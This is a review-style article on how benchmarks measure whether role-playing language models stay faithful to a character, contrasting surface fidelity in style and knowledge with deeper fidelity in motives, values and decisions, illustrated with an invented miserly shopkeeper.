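# Measuring whether role-playing language models are faithful to a character beyond surface style

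## Role-playing models and the parts of a character test

A role-playing agent is a language model instructed or trained to speak and act as a given character. The character may come from a novel, a script or a history book, or a user may have invented it. The survey *From Persona to Personalization* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes such characters from demographic types ("a mathematician") and digital copies of individual users, which models also imitate. Character fidelity is the degree to which the model's words and actions match the character it plays. Since about 2023, researchers have been building benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method) to measure it.

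Most of the demand comes from entertainment and companionship. *ArcANE* (2026) lists interactive fiction, game characters, emotional companions and personalised assistants. *Role-Playing Agents Driven by Large Language Models* (Wang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) cites a May 2025 industry report that gave Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters, over 25 million monthly users. Social scientists also use role-playing models. *ANIMASK* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) mentions simulated societies and synthetic survey respondents, which are model-played characters who answer in place of real people. These uses need different kinds of fidelity. A companion app probably works well enough if its character sounds right but makes bland choices, whereas researchers use a simulated society to study the choices its characters make.

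### How developers make an agent

The easiest method is to write a character profile, a text that describes the character, and put it in the model's prompt. For example, an invented character named Josiah Pell is sixty and sells rope and lamp oil in a small port. He speaks in short, grudging sentences and likes to say that a penny is a penny. He counts the till twice every night. His father died in the workhouse, and Pell is terrified of ending up there too. He values security far more than kindness. This description is already a usable profile, but research profiles are longer. Zhang and colleagues' profiles include a card for traits, speech, relationships and private knowledge, a long-term motivation with a current goal, and a record of the turning points in the character's life.

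A whole novel may not fit in a prompt, so developers also store the source text and retrieve the passages relevant to the current scene. A third method is fine-tuning, or training the model further on examples of role-play. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2023) used all three in *RoleLLM*, on 100 characters from scripts. They gave GPT-4 a description and a few catchphrases, and a search function added the five most relevant exchanges from the character's own dialogue. They then fine-tuned smaller open models on 168,093 role-play samples, most of them generated by GPT models. A description with catchphrases adapted the fine-tuned models to new roles better than retrieved dialogue did, and took up less of the prompt. Newer work adds reinforcement learning, in which the model receives rewards instead of examples to copy. *Character-R1* (2026) rewards a model for looking up the character's attributes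 in its reasoning before it replies.

Developers can start from a general model or from one that a company has trained for role-play. *DynSess* (2026) compared four of each. The general models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the role-play models included MiniMax-M2-HER.

Either way, the character lands on a model that already has habits. Zhang and colleagues write this as a product of two weights:

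P(action | character, history) ∝ q(action) × w(action)

Here q is how strongly the profile implies an action, and w is how readily the model produces that action whatever character it is playing. Pell's profile strongly implies refusing a favour, so q is large for refusal. If the model tends to avoid unkindness, w is small and can cancel the large q, in which case the model plays Pell as generous.

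### The four parts of a test

Every fidelity test needs a source for the character, a way to elicit a response, a reference answer or rubric, and a scorer. Results depend on all four, which is one reason scores from different benchmarks rarely match.

For an established character, one from a published work or from history, the test maker can look up what the character did in a source text. But the model may have seen that text in training and may be remembering the plot. One remedy is anonymised evaluation, which hides the character's name so that the model must work from the profile. *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation* (2026) uses this method. *ACTOR* (2026) instructs the model to treat the supplied profile, memories and scene as the complete history and to ignore what it knows of the novel. This is a weaker safeguard because it relies on the model to comply. *ACTOR* also includes runs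 that withhold the book's identity.

Synthetic characters, which exist only in the test, remove the memory problem. *RoleCDE* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2026) took 8,000 one-sentence descriptions, such as one of a trade compliance officer, and used GPT-4o to expand each into a full profile. But no author has decided what the compliance officer does next. The same is true of Pell, so a question about him has a right answer only where his profile settles it.

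A tester can elicit responses by holding a conversation with the agent. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *InCharacter*, interviewed agents playing 32 characters with questions from 14 psychological scales. *Guess What I am Thinking* (2025) asks for an inner thought, which is what the character thinks but does not say aloud. Other tests stop at a decision point, where the character must choose between courses of action, and offer a list of options. *ACTOR*, for example, asks which action the character would most likely take next. Fixed options make scoring easy, but a model can pick the right one by chance. If the options are that Pell forgives a debt or refuses to, random guessing is right half the time.

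A character test also needs a reference answer that counts as correct. The strongest is what the author wrote, which LifeChoice uses for its 1,401 decisions by characters in novels. RoleLLM's reference answers came from GPT models instead, and Chen and colleagues warn that an advanced language model typically writes the "ground truth" in such tests. A high score on RoleLLM's Hannibal Lecter therefore partly reflects similarity to GPT-4's version of him.

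A reference answer can also be a list of numbers. *PsyMem* (2025) rates the character and the agent from 1 to 5 on traits and values. It divides the root mean squared difference between their ratings by the width of the scale, then subtracts the result from 1 to get a similarity score. Suppose Pell should score 5 on security and 1 on benevolence, and the agent scores 5 and 3. The differences are 0 and 2, so the root mean squared difference is about 1.41 and the similarity is about 0.65. The formula doesn't show whether 0.65 is a good score for an agent that plays a miser as fairly kind.

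When no reference answer exists, test makers write a rubric, a set of criteria for scoring a reply. The rubric in *EvolvingWorld* (2026) penalises replies in which an ordinary farmer displays knowledge of advanced magical theory, or in which a character starts to sound like a generic AI assistant.

The scorer may be a person, a program or, increasingly, a judge model, which is a language model that scores another model's role-play. A program may check for an exact match or measure overlap in wording, as the ROUGE-L metric used in RoleLLM does. A judge model receives the prompt, the reply and the rubric. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes three formats: the judge gives one reply an absolute score, picks the better of two replies, or rates a reply against a reference answer. Judge models do much of the scoring in this field because conversation has no single correct wording,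 but it is far from settled how well they understand characters. Some tests combine scorers. For example, *MemRole* (2026) uses a judge model to grade open conversation from 0 to 100, but scores decisions by checking whether the model picked what the character chose.

### Six aspects of one shopkeeper

Mrs Dunn, a widow, owes Pell four pounds and asks him to forgive the debt. A test could cover six aspects of his answer.

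- Style is how he talks: clipped and grudging, with his pet phrase.
- Knowledge is what he knows and what he can't know. He knows the sum in his ledger and the price of lamp oil. He has never heard of a credit score.
- Behaviour is his outward conduct and habits, such as counting the till twice.
- Motivation is what moves him to a particular act, here his dread of the workhouse.
- Values are what he ranks above what, in this scene and in others: security over kindness.
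- Decisions are what he does when he has to pick, in this case between forgiving and refusing.

In RoleLLM, Wang and colleagues want a model to match the character's style, both in vocabulary (a pirate's "matey") and in the syntax and tone of the character's sample dialogue. They divide knowledge into facts from the script, such as Iron Man building his first suit in a cave, and general expertise, such as his business skill. The model also shouldn't know more than the character would. Chen and colleagues give the example of a Socrates who can write computer code.

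Motives and values are hard to treat this way, partly because well-written characters are seldom simply consistent. *Operation Veja* (2026) argues that a believable character keeps negotiating between conflicting values, and that current models miss this. If Pell had been fond of Mrs Dunn's late husband, refusing her would be hard for him, and a faithful performance would have to show that.

Given the profile as written, Pell should refuse. Suppose one model replies, "Four pounds, Mrs Dunn. A penny is a penny. Still, you've had a hard winter. I'll strike it out." A rubric for style would give this reply close to full marks because it sounds like Pell, even though Pell wouldn't make that choice.

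Another model replies, "I'm so sorry for your loss, and I understand how stressful this must be. Unfortunately, I'm unable to waive the balance at this time." Pell refuses, but sounds like a customer service representative. A multiple-choice test, which records only the refusal, would mark the reply correct.

A third reply is harder to judge: "No. A penny is a penny. Let you off once and you'd never learn to manage, and I'll not do you that harm." The voice and choice are both right, so it would pass a style rubric and a choice test. But the reason he gives is Mrs Dunn's own good, while in his profile Pell is afraid for himself. A real miser might say exactly this as a cover. His inner thought would help to tell the two motives apart, and so would a second scene in which her good conflicts with his getting the money. If her brother quietly offered to pay the whole debt, a Pell who wanted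 her to learn a lesson would turn the money down, while a frightened Pell would take it.

*MemRole* keeps such failures apart in its list of errors, with one entry for an inconsistent voice and another for a misidentified motive.

### Where surface ends and depth begins

A model has surface fidelity when it matches a character's speaking style, knowledge and outward behaviour, and deep fidelity when it matches the character's motives, values and decisions. The contrast goes back at least to 2023, when *InCharacter* observed that existing methods mainly covered knowledge and linguistic patterns, and proposed measuring personality next. The following year, Chen and colleagues ranked these traits, calling style and knowledge "superficial" and personality and thought deeper. *Capturing Minds, Not Just Words* (2024) draws the same contrast in its title. By 2026, Wang, Chen and Xiao were describing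 the field as having moved from rules and templates, through imitation of style, to what they call cognitive simulation.

Researchers distinguish the surface of a character from what lies deeper, but they disagree about what counts as surface. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the essays of the Chinese writer Lu Xun. *Beyond Profile*, their paper, treats biographical facts and limited dialogue as surface, in contrast to worldview, ethics and belief. Lai and colleagues count behaviour as surface.

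| Work | Surface | Deep |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chen and colleagues | style, knowledge | personality, thought (including motives and decisions) |
| Wang and colleagues, *Beyond Profile* | biographical facts, limited dialogue | worldview, ethics, beliefs |
| Lai and colleagues, *RoleCDE* | style, behaviour, knowledge | motivation, values, decisions |

The distinction between surface and deeper fidelity matters most for personality. In *RoleCDE*, Lai and colleagues cite the Chen survey for the field's shift towards deep fidelity, but they classify *InCharacter* as a test of style and behaviour, while the survey treats it as a test of the deeper layer. *InCharacter* found that the best agents matched the personalities that people perceive in the characters with up to 80.7% accuracy. That result is evidence of deeper fidelity under the survey's classification, but only of surface fidelity under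 *RoleCDE*'s.

RoleCDE's distinction seems the more useful of the two. An agent can answer a questionnaire as a miser would and then forgive a debt, so the two abilities need separate scores. But Chen and colleagues have a point that personality shapes a person's thoughts as well as their manner, and a good personality test may measure some of both.

The name of a score doesn't reliably indicate what it measures. *MemRole*'s Character Fidelity score covers personality, linguistic style, knowledge, relationships and behaviour. *PsyMem* uses the same name for a score that covers personality, values, social style and decision-making, but not how the character talks. Two models could therefore rank in opposite orders on the two scores without either test being wrong. *AdaMARP* (2026) groups speaking style with the stability of motives and values under Character Consistency, so a reader who sees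 only the total cannot tell which of the two went wrong.

### Whether a test measures what its name promises

Psychologists call this the problem of construct validity, or whether a test measures the quality it is named after. The idea comes from tests of things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand in for some phenomenon, and examines how well they do so. It reviews 445 language model benchmarks. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity, and nearly half of the definitions they gave for what they were measuring were contested.

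Two standard checks are convergent validity, which means that tests of the same quality should agree, and discriminant validity, which means that tests of different qualities should not agree too closely. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the example of a maths benchmark whose scores track history trivia scores as closely as they track those on another maths benchmark. Such a benchmark may only be measuring a general ability to do well on benchmarks. Similarly, if a test of Pell's decisions always ranks models in the same order as a test of his voice, there is little reason to think it measures decisions.

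*ANIMASK* provides some evidence that the two are separate. Zhang and colleagues had six models play out 40 stories and interviewed the characters during them about their knowledge, relationships and traits. Average grades from a judge model ranged from 87 to 96 out of 100, so the characters were still recognisable. At each of 3,846 decision points, the researchers then removed the profile and left only the character's name, location and factual memories. In about three-quarters of cases, the profile already allowed the model's default choice. The profile changed the outcome in fewer than one case in five, and a character's interview score did not predict how far its profile moved its choices. A refusal from Pell is therefore weak evidence of fidelity until someone has checked whether the same model would also have turned Mrs Dunn away without his profile.

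## Which aspects of character the benchmarks cover

Most role-playing benchmarks test how a character talks, and very few test what the character decides. Lai and colleagues give the most detailed count in their June 2026 paper on RoleCDE, their own test of characters in dilemmas. They compared 21 benchmarks on six aspects of character and ticked each aspect that a benchmark explicitly evaluates. The table below groups benchmarks with the same ticks. RoleBench is the test set that came with RoleLLM.

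| Benchmarks | Style | Behaviour | Knowledge | Motivation | Values | Decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| QRPDA | ✓ | | | | | |
| RoleEval, RoleFact | | | ✓ | | | |
| Character-LLM, ChatHaruhi, RoleBench, MMRole, CoSER | ✓ | | ✓ | | | |
| InCharacter, RolePlot, EmoCharacter | ✓ | ✓ | | | | |
| SocialBench, RoleAgent, CharacterBox, Crab, RAIDEN, RoleMRC | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | |
| Moral RolePlay | ✓ | ✓ | | | ✓ | |
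| PersonaGym | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | |
| RVBench | | ✓ | | | ✓ | ✓ |
| RoleCDE | | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Total out of 21 | 17 | 13 | 13 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

Seventeen of the 21 benchmarks are not marked as covering any deep aspect of character. Apart from RoleCDE itself, only PersonaGym is marked as covering motivation, and only RVBench as covering decisions.

The shift towards deep fidelity that Lai and colleagues describe looks slow in their table. One of the eight benchmarks they date to 2024 has a tick for deep fidelity, as do two of the nine from 2025.

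Neither of the two benchmarks that test decisions also tests style, so no benchmark in the table could show that a model gets Pell's voice right but his choice wrong. Researchers can run two benchmarks side by side, as Lai and colleagues did with RoleCDE and RoleBench, but then they are testing style and decisions on different sets of characters.

### Omissions

The table is incomplete, and some of the missing benchmarks test deep fidelity. These include LifeChoice, which uses decisions from novels; ROLETHINK, the test of inner thoughts from *Guess What I am Thinking*; and a 2024 task in which Xinfeng Yuan and colleagues had models identify characters' motives using profiles. The table also omits RPEval, which covers decisions and moral alignment and comes from *Role-Playing Evaluation for Large Language Models* (El Boudouri, Nuninger and colleagues, 2025).

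Leaving out Yuan's task may be justified, since a model can understand a character's motives without playing the character. The omission of LifeChoice and RPEval is harder to explain, because both test role-playing decisions and appeared at least a year before RoleCDE. If inner thoughts count as motives, adding all four would raise the counts for motivation and decisions from two to four each, and the count for values from four to five.

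The list also omits some surface tests, such as CharacterEval, which scores Chinese role-play on 13 metrics, and TimeChara, which tests whether a character keeps to what they could know at a given point in the story. Both are described in the 2026 survey by Wang and colleagues. A complete list would have more ticks for both surface and decision tests, and it would take many omitted decision tests to close the gap of 17 to 4. Wang and colleagues, whose survey does not introduce a benchmark, also conclude that existing metrics focus mainly on fluency.

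Lai and colleagues are introducing their own benchmark, RoleCDE, so they gain from showing a gap that it fills. RoleCDE is the only entry in their table with ticks for all three deep aspects, though they leave its boxes for style and knowledge empty. *AdaMARP* and *EvolvingWorld* also contain tables comparing the features of datasets and frameworks, and in each table the paper's own entry has a tick in every feature column. The two tables conflict on whether CharacterGLM, a role-playing system from 2024, includes characters' actions, which should be easier to determine than whether a benchmark evaluates motivation.

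### Checking the ticks

A tick means only that a benchmark has a score for an aspect, not that the score is valid. Some of the ticks are doubtful even by that standard.

Lai and colleagues are right to tick RVBench for values and decisions. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the benchmark gives agents playing 25 characters a psychological questionnaire about values, then puts them in dilemmas to see whether their behaviour fits the characters' ranking of values. But Lai and colleagues argue that the questionnaire is open to bias from the model's training data and that the dilemmas are often only loosely tied to the role. The ticks are consistent with their rule, but someone reading the table could easily miss that they don't fully trust either score.

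Moral RolePlay's tick for values seems to overstate how much it tests them, since Lai and colleagues themselves write that it mainly evaluates the quality of the portrayal, such as language and consistent behaviour.

The table has no column for personality, so InCharacter's interviews count towards style and behaviour. Counting them towards style is less defensible than counting them towards behaviour, because an agent can give the answers of a suspicious, anxious man without sounding like Pell.

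PersonaGym seems to get its tick for motivation from tasks in which the agent justifies an action after the fact. These tasks score the explanation, which may cite a motive that had nothing to do with the action. Pell's claim to be refusing for Mrs Dunn's own good may be such a justification. RoleCDE has the same weakness, since its evidence about motives is the reason the model writes alongside its choice. Lai and colleagues also say that PersonaGym includes "decision-theoretic tasks" but leave its decisions box empty. This may be consistent if those tasks score only the explanation, but both the tick and the empty box depend on where one draws the line between choosing an action and defending it.

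CoSER, by contrast, may be missing a tick for behaviour. According to the comparison in *AdaMARP*, its conversations contain actions and thoughts as well as speech. A benchmark gets the tick only if it also scores the actions. The empty box is therefore right only if CoSER's scoring ignores them, which would be surprising since the dataset records them.

These doubts would not change the overall pattern, but they make the small counts for the deeper aspects of character uncertain. A stricter reader could reduce the ticks for values from four to three and those for motivation from two to none.

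### When a rubric names motivation

By 2026, test makers had begun to include motives and values in their rubrics for open role-play. *AdaMARP* includes a benchmark in which a judge model, GPT-5-Chat, reads a 20-turn conversation and gives the main character twelve scores from 0 to 10. One score, "Motivation & Value Stability", is for whether the character's stated motivations and core values persist and guide decisions, without abrupt shifts. *EvolvingWorld* has a similar criterion called "Motivation-Driven Behavior", and another for the quality of the motivation that the agent writes for its character before each scene.

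Both benchmarks would be marked as covering motivation under the rule that Lai and colleagues used, but it is less clear that they measure it. In *AdaMARP*, the agent receives a motivation for the scene together with the profile, and the judge sees the same motivation. For example, a model playing Pell might be told that he wants his four pounds back because he dreads the workhouse. It could then score well by mentioning the workhouse in a thought and refusing Mrs Dunn. This would show that the model can act on a motive it has been given, which is useful to know, but not that it could work out the motive from Pell's history.

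The motivation scores are also hard to tell apart from the style scores. *AdaMARP* reports average scores for 24 models and fine-tuned variants, and the correlation between the two sets of averages is about 0.97. Without the four models with the lowest style scores, it is still about 0.87. This does not prove that the judge is rating the same quality twice, because stronger models may be better at both. But evidence that the scores measure different qualities would have to come from models that do well on one and badly on the other, and *AdaMARP* includes hardly any.

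*EvolvingWorld* gives the judge one criterion at a time, which reduces the risk that a single impression will influence every score. Its scores differ a little more between criteria. For example, Kimi-K2.5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash score almost the same on style, at 61 and 62 out of 100, but 88 and 76 on motivation-driven behaviour.

The difficulty there is that one score covers three things:

- whether decisions can be traced to the character's core motivation
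- whether thought, speech and action agree with one another
- whether values stay stable unless the plot gives a reason for them to change

The judge starts at 50 points, then adds as many as ten for each merit and subtracts as many as ten for each fault. A strength in one of the three can therefore make up for a weakness in another. If a model plays Pell as a stern teacher of thrift, and his thoughts, words and actions all fit that reading, the model can earn points for coherence even though it has given Pell the wrong motive.

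Human ratings could show whether the motivation criteria work, but neither project had people rate its motivation criterion separately. The *AdaMARP* team decided that annotators would struggle to score all twelve criteria reliably, so three evaluators compared pairs of conversations and chose the model that portrayed the main character better. They preferred the team's fine-tuned model to the original about 80% of the time, which supports the training method but doesn't test the motivation score. In *EvolvingWorld*, annotators compared models on overall character consistency, which combines motivation with style and adherence to the profile. They also judged the agents' self-written motivations as a separate category.

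The name of a criterion can be misleading. CharacterBench, another role-playing benchmark, has two scores for morality. According to *AdaMARP*, one of them rewards the model for keeping to ethical standards even when the character's profile contains toxic traits. That may be a sensible safety test, but it would penalize a model for faithfully playing a cruel character.

One way to test whether a motivation score measures motivation is to change the character's motive and keep everything else the same. Suppose a judge reads two versions of Pell's refusal. In one he says, "No. A penny is a penny. I'll not end in the workhouse for your sake." In the other he refuses just as curtly, but for Mrs Dunn's own good. Only the first reason matches his profile, so a judge that gives both versions the same motivation score is not measuring motivation. Until a test passes a check like this, the mention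 of motives in its rubric shows only that its makers hoped to measure them.

### Why coverage is uneven

Much of the imbalance probably exists because reference answers are easier to get for some aspects of character than for others. A test maker can look up a character's birthplace, friends and catchphrases in the source text. RoleEval has 6,000 multiple-choice questions about 300 characters, according to Wang and colleagues. RVBench, which needs a set of values for every character, has 25 characters. RoleCDE covers thousands of roles, but Lai and colleagues had GPT-4o write the values on both sides of each conflict. People then removed cases where the conflict was ambiguous or easy to reconcile.

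In RPEval, El Boudouri and colleagues tested whether characters stay within their knowledge without using human annotators, because a keyword filter can catch, for example, a twelfth-century monk who names a film director. Decisions and moral choices were just as easy to score, since the model only had to answer yes or no, but the characters were synthetic, so no source text supplied the right answers.

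The researchers therefore asked volunteers to answer in character. They kept a yes-or-no scenario only if it had at least three responses and more than 70% of them agreed. Together with a similar vote on characters' emotions, this cut 18,850 scenarios to 9,018. Some scenarios were lost only because there were too few volunteers. Voting makes the answer key more reliable, but it also makes the test easier by removing choices over which readers disagree. These are likely to include the conflicts between values that *Operation Veja* describes as essential to a believable character.

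Surface aspects aren't always easier to test, however. El Boudouri and colleagues gave low priority to conversational style and personality because judging them usually takes a longer conversation, whereas a decision fits into one reply. For established characters, benchmark designers can take decisions from a novel as readily as catchphrases, as LifeChoice shows.

The field's history may matter more here. *AdaMARP* compares 12 earlier role-playing datasets, all of which contain speech. Only Crab and CoSER contain actions, and only CoSER has thoughts running through the dialogue. Researchers who started from dialogue had plenty of lines to compare for style. To test decisions, they would have had to find decision points in a story and write believable alternatives that the character rejected.

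Motives take even more work to establish, because a novel may never state them, or may state them through a narrator who is wrong. Two careful readers can agree that Pell refused Mrs Dunn but disagree about why.

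## Speaking style and character knowledge

Testers commonly score how a character talks in one of three ways: a program counts the words a reply shares with a reference line, a scoring model trained on human ratings rates the reply, or a general-purpose judge model applies a rubric. Knowledge seems easier to score because testers can check facts, though a good test has to cover both what the character should know and what the character can't know. Recent models still do badly on parts of the second.

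### Counting shared words

The usual measure of overlap is ROUGE-L, which comes from research on automatic summaries. It finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, skipping any words in between. If that sequence has L words, the reference has m words and the reply has n words, then:

recall = L / m

precision = L / n

ROUGE-L = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2L / (m + n)

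Some versions give recall more weight than precision, but this is the common form.

Suppose the reference line for a miser such as Pell is "I will not forgive a penny of it" (eight words). One model replies, "I will forgive every penny of it" (seven words). The longest shared sequence is "I will forgive penny of it", so L is 6, recall is 0.75, precision is about 0.86 and the score is 12/15, or 0.80. A second model replies, "You owe me and you shall pay." This reply scores 0 because it shares no words with the reference, although it is the only one that keeps the character's refusal to forgive the debt.

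BLEU, a machine translation metric, measures how many of the reply's short word sequences also occur in the reference. It does no better here, because six of the first reply's seven words and three of its six word pairs appear in the reference, while the second reply shares no words with it.

It is fairer to ask whether these measures detect style, since nobody designed them to detect decisions. RoleBench relies on them heavily. Wang and colleagues report a ROUGE-L score for each model against each of three kinds of reference: plain answers to general instructions, GPT-4's in-character answers to the same instructions, and answers to questions about the character's own story. They treat the second score as the measure of style.

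The general instructions often have nothing to do with the character. In one, a model playing Hannibal Lecter must say how many items are in a list of fruit. The reference answer begins "Three, my dear", names the fruit and ends by complimenting the selection. The reply "Three. The list contains an apple, a banana and a cherry." has none of Lecter's voice, but it would score about two-thirds on ROUGE-L. The GPT-4 system that produced the references averaged only 57.6 out of 100 on the style measure.

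People's preferences did not follow the style scores either. In the 2023 results, Character.AI scored 41.9 on style and RoleLLaMA-7B, the team's small fine-tuned model, scored 32.9. But when three graduate students compared each model's replies with those of the GPT-4 system, they preferred RoleLLaMA's 52% of the time and Character.AI's 30% of the time. The students judged the replies as a whole, so this doesn't prove that RoleLLaMA had the better style, but it casts some doubt on the style score.

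The references have problems too. Annotators found that 84% of a sample reflected the character's speaking style and personality. Wang and colleagues also trained a LLaMA model on real dialogue from the scripts, and its style score fell from 12.9 to 8.3. They attribute the drop to noise in the scripts, which is probably part of the explanation, since the model's plain answers got worse too. But GPT-4 wrote the style references, so a model that reproduced the screenwriter's intended speech exactly would have no particular advantage.

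More recent results support the same conclusion. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RoleMRC*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that scored a ROUGE-L of 0.37 on RoleBench's test of different roles, compared with 0.26 for the standard 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The training data included 16,000 RoleBench samples, so the smaller model had probably learned, among other things, how RoleBench's references tend to be worded.

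Lu and colleagues compared two versions of Llama 3.1 8B on their own test set. They trained the first to reproduce reference answers, and trained the second further on pairs of answers to prefer the in-character one to the plain one. The first had the higher ROUGE-L (0.38 against 0.30), but GPT-4 Turbo judged about 70% of its replies to be in the role's style, compared with 97% of the second's. GPT-4 Turbo's judgment is more believable here because the extra training directly rewarded the difference between a styled answer and a plain one, so a developer who chose between the models by ROUGE-L would probably have picked the one with less style.

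### Trained scoring models and rubrics

CharacterEval, which Quan Tu and colleagues released in 2024, uses a scoring model called CharacterRM instead of counting words. CharacterRM rates replies given in the role of 77 characters from Chinese fiction. According to *CPO* (2025), the benchmark scores a character's way of talking separately from behaviour and knowledge. Three knowledge scores measure how much knowledge the reply shows, whether that knowledge is accurate, and whether the reply makes things up.

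*Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation* used CharacterEval in 2026 to score three models on a scale from 1 to 5. Higher is better in every column.

| Model | Way of talking | Knowledge shown | Accuracy | Avoiding invention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.32 | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.29 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.19 | 2.04 | 3.01 | 3.03 |
| GPT-4o | 3.02 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 3.02 |

GPT-4o's replies show more knowledge than Llama's but sound less like the character, so it is somewhat useful to score knowledge and style separately. These scores come from tests where the characters' names were visible, and hiding the names lowered most of them slightly. None of these models is recent, but *Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) still relied on the scoring model in June 2026. A scorer trained on replies from 2024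 may not accurately score a reply that is better than any in its training data.

Some evidence also suggests that CharacterEval was a poor guide from the start. In *CHARACTERBENCH*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues had ten people chat with ten models in Chinese for at least 20 turns and score them overall. They then compared the resulting ranking with those from several benchmarks, using a rank correlation where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. CharacterEval's correlation was 0.21, and 0.19 when people chatted only with fictional characters, the kind it was built for. The team's own benchmark, CharacterBench, reached 0.73. Ten models is a small sample, and the team had an interest in the result, but 0.21 is still low.

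One reason may be that CharacterEval gives the model a conversation someone else has written and scores only the next reply. *CPO* warns that this can misrepresent how a model performs over many turns. For example, a model that slips out of a character's voice by the tenth turn could still score well, because the earlier turns in each item already contain good examples of the voice.

Averages can also hide trade-offs. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) reports that training Qwen2.5 with a standard reward model raised its scores for knowledge and attractiveness, but the 7-billion-parameter version's score for conversational ability fell from 3.69 to 3.57.

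A rubric for a general-purpose judge is easier to change than a trained scorer, but many rubrics don't isolate style. In one prompt from *RoleRMBench & RoleRM* (2025), the judge has to combine seven factors, including character consistency, plot progression and safety, into one number. The prompt also gives two conflicting scales, first 1 to 10 and then integers from 0 to 9. The yes-or-no question about style in RoleMRC is cruder, but it is clear what a "yes" means.

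### Questions that draw a feature out

In the CharacterEval scores above, every model did worst on the amount of knowledge shown. The conversations may be the cause, rather than the models. If a user says good morning to Napoleon, a good reply may contain nothing about Austerlitz or the rest of his life for a scorer to assess.

Zhou and colleagues designed CharacterBench around this problem. It has 22,859 human-annotated samples covering 3,956 characters, and scores replies on 11 dimensions. The team calls a dimension dense if it can be judged from every reply, as with how human the character seems, and sparse if it shows up only occasionally, as with memory, knowledge, persona and emotion. For sparse dimensions, the team picks a detail from the profile or the conversation and writes a question that tests it. For example, if the profile places a character in 17th-century England, the user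 might ask whether he is familiar with computers.

This scheme counts speaking style as sparse, as part of the character's behaviour. Every reply has some style, but a distinctive habit, such as ending sentences with a proverb, may not show up in any given reply. For part of the test, the team replaced the behaviour in characters' profiles with a new description from a set of 130, so the model had to follow that description and couldn't rely on what it remembered of the character's usual manner.

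Targeted questions also make replies easier to score, because the test maker knows in advance what a good reply should contain. Zhou and colleagues trained a scoring model, CharacterJudge, on the human annotations. In Chinese, its scores for factual accuracy had a correlation of 0.92 with human scores when it was given the target detail, but only 0.52 without it. For behaviour, which includes style, the correlation was only 0.62 to 0.65 even with the target detail. Knowledge therefore seems easier to score automatically than style, at least when the scorer is given the answer.

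Pointed questions have the drawback of being unlike most conversations. Few users ask a 17th-century sailor about computers unless they are trying to trick the model. CharacterBench can show that a model fails on such questions, but not how often a user would run into the failure.

### What the character should know

Shen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *RoleEval*, tested whether models had the relevant facts. They wrote 20 multiple-choice questions about each of 300 real and fictional people. Seventeen cover basic facts, such as relationships and abilities. The other three require the model to combine facts, such as working out which event in Donald Trump's life came before his investment in a football team. Each question has four options, so random guessing would average 25% correct.

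To control the difficulty, the team kept a character's questions only if GPT-4 answered between 30% and 90% of them correctly, GPT-3.5 answered no more than 80% correctly, and GPT-4 was at least 15 percentage points ahead. This produces a test that separates strong models from weak ones, but it also selects for questions on which GPT-4 beats GPT-3.5, so GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 on the test is not a finding.

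In these scores, which are now three years old, GPT-4 correctly answered about 76% of the English questions on internationally known characters. On characters popular in China, the Chinese model Qwen-72B scored 66% in Chinese, ahead of GPT-4's 63%. When Shen and colleagues asked the same questions in English, Qwen-72B's score fell to 50% and GPT-4's to 60%. A model's knowledge of a character can apparently depend on the language of the questions, so a knowledge score applies only to the language tested.

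RoleEval consists of questions about characters and doesn't involve role-play. CharacterBench comes closer to role-play. In its test of factual accuracy, the model gets a short profile of one of 105 celebrities, and a user asks about details that the profile leaves out. In the 2024 results, none of the 18 models averaged more than 3 out of 5. They did better at staying within the character's world, where Claude 3 Opus scored 4.45 in English. The team converted the two scores from different scales, so the comparison is rough.

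### What the character should not know

A model's training data usually covers far more than its character would know, and may include other stories, later inventions and the end of the character's own story. When such knowledge appears in a reply, researchers call it character hallucination. The term is a little misleading, because the facts are often true even though the character wouldn't know them.

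*Mitigating Hallucination in Fictional Character Role-Play* (Sadeq, Xie and colleagues, 2024) introduces a set of 72,000 interviews with more than 2,000 characters from film and play scripts. A quarter are adversarial questions that mix up stories. One asks Anakin Skywalker, from *Star Wars*, how his friendship with Spock, from *Star Trek*, influenced his decisions. A model with ordinary role-play prompting answered as if the friendship were real.

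The team scores a reply by having a model split it into single factual claims and check each one. The fact score is the proportion of claims that are supported. If Anakin makes five claims and three are supported, his score is 0.6. A role-playing model could raise its score by saying very little, so the team also counts the supported claims in each reply.

The paper's method for reducing these errors, RoleFact, checks a draft reply before the user sees it. It keeps claims that are supported by retrieved passages from the script. For any other claim, it asks the model several times whether the claim fits the story, and keeps it if at least 60% of the answers are yes. With GPT-3.5, RoleFact raised the fact score on adversarial questions from 0.61 to 0.72, while the number of supported claims per reply barely changed. In interviews set at a particular scene, claims about later events fell from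 26.5 to 14.7 per 100 replies.

A stricter filter, which kept only claims that the retrieved passages supported, raised human ratings of factuality from 4.9 to 6.0 out of 7 but lowered ratings of style from 5.2 to 4.3. RoleFact scored 6.1 for factuality and 5.3 for style. The model's memory is evidently useful as well as risky. When Sadeq and colleagues hid the names in RoleFact's prompts, its fact score fell to 0.56, which suggests that much of what it got right came from memory.

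Models have more trouble leaving out later events in the character's own story. *TimeChara* (Ahn, Lee et al., 2024) places 14 characters from four novel series, including *Harry Potter* and *The Hunger Games*, at particular moments in their stories. Some of its 10,895 questions are about events still to come, such as asking first-year Harry who his wife is. Others cover past events the character attended, past events the character missed, and general knowledge of the past. This last group includes questions with false premises, such as how Harry ended up in Slytherin.

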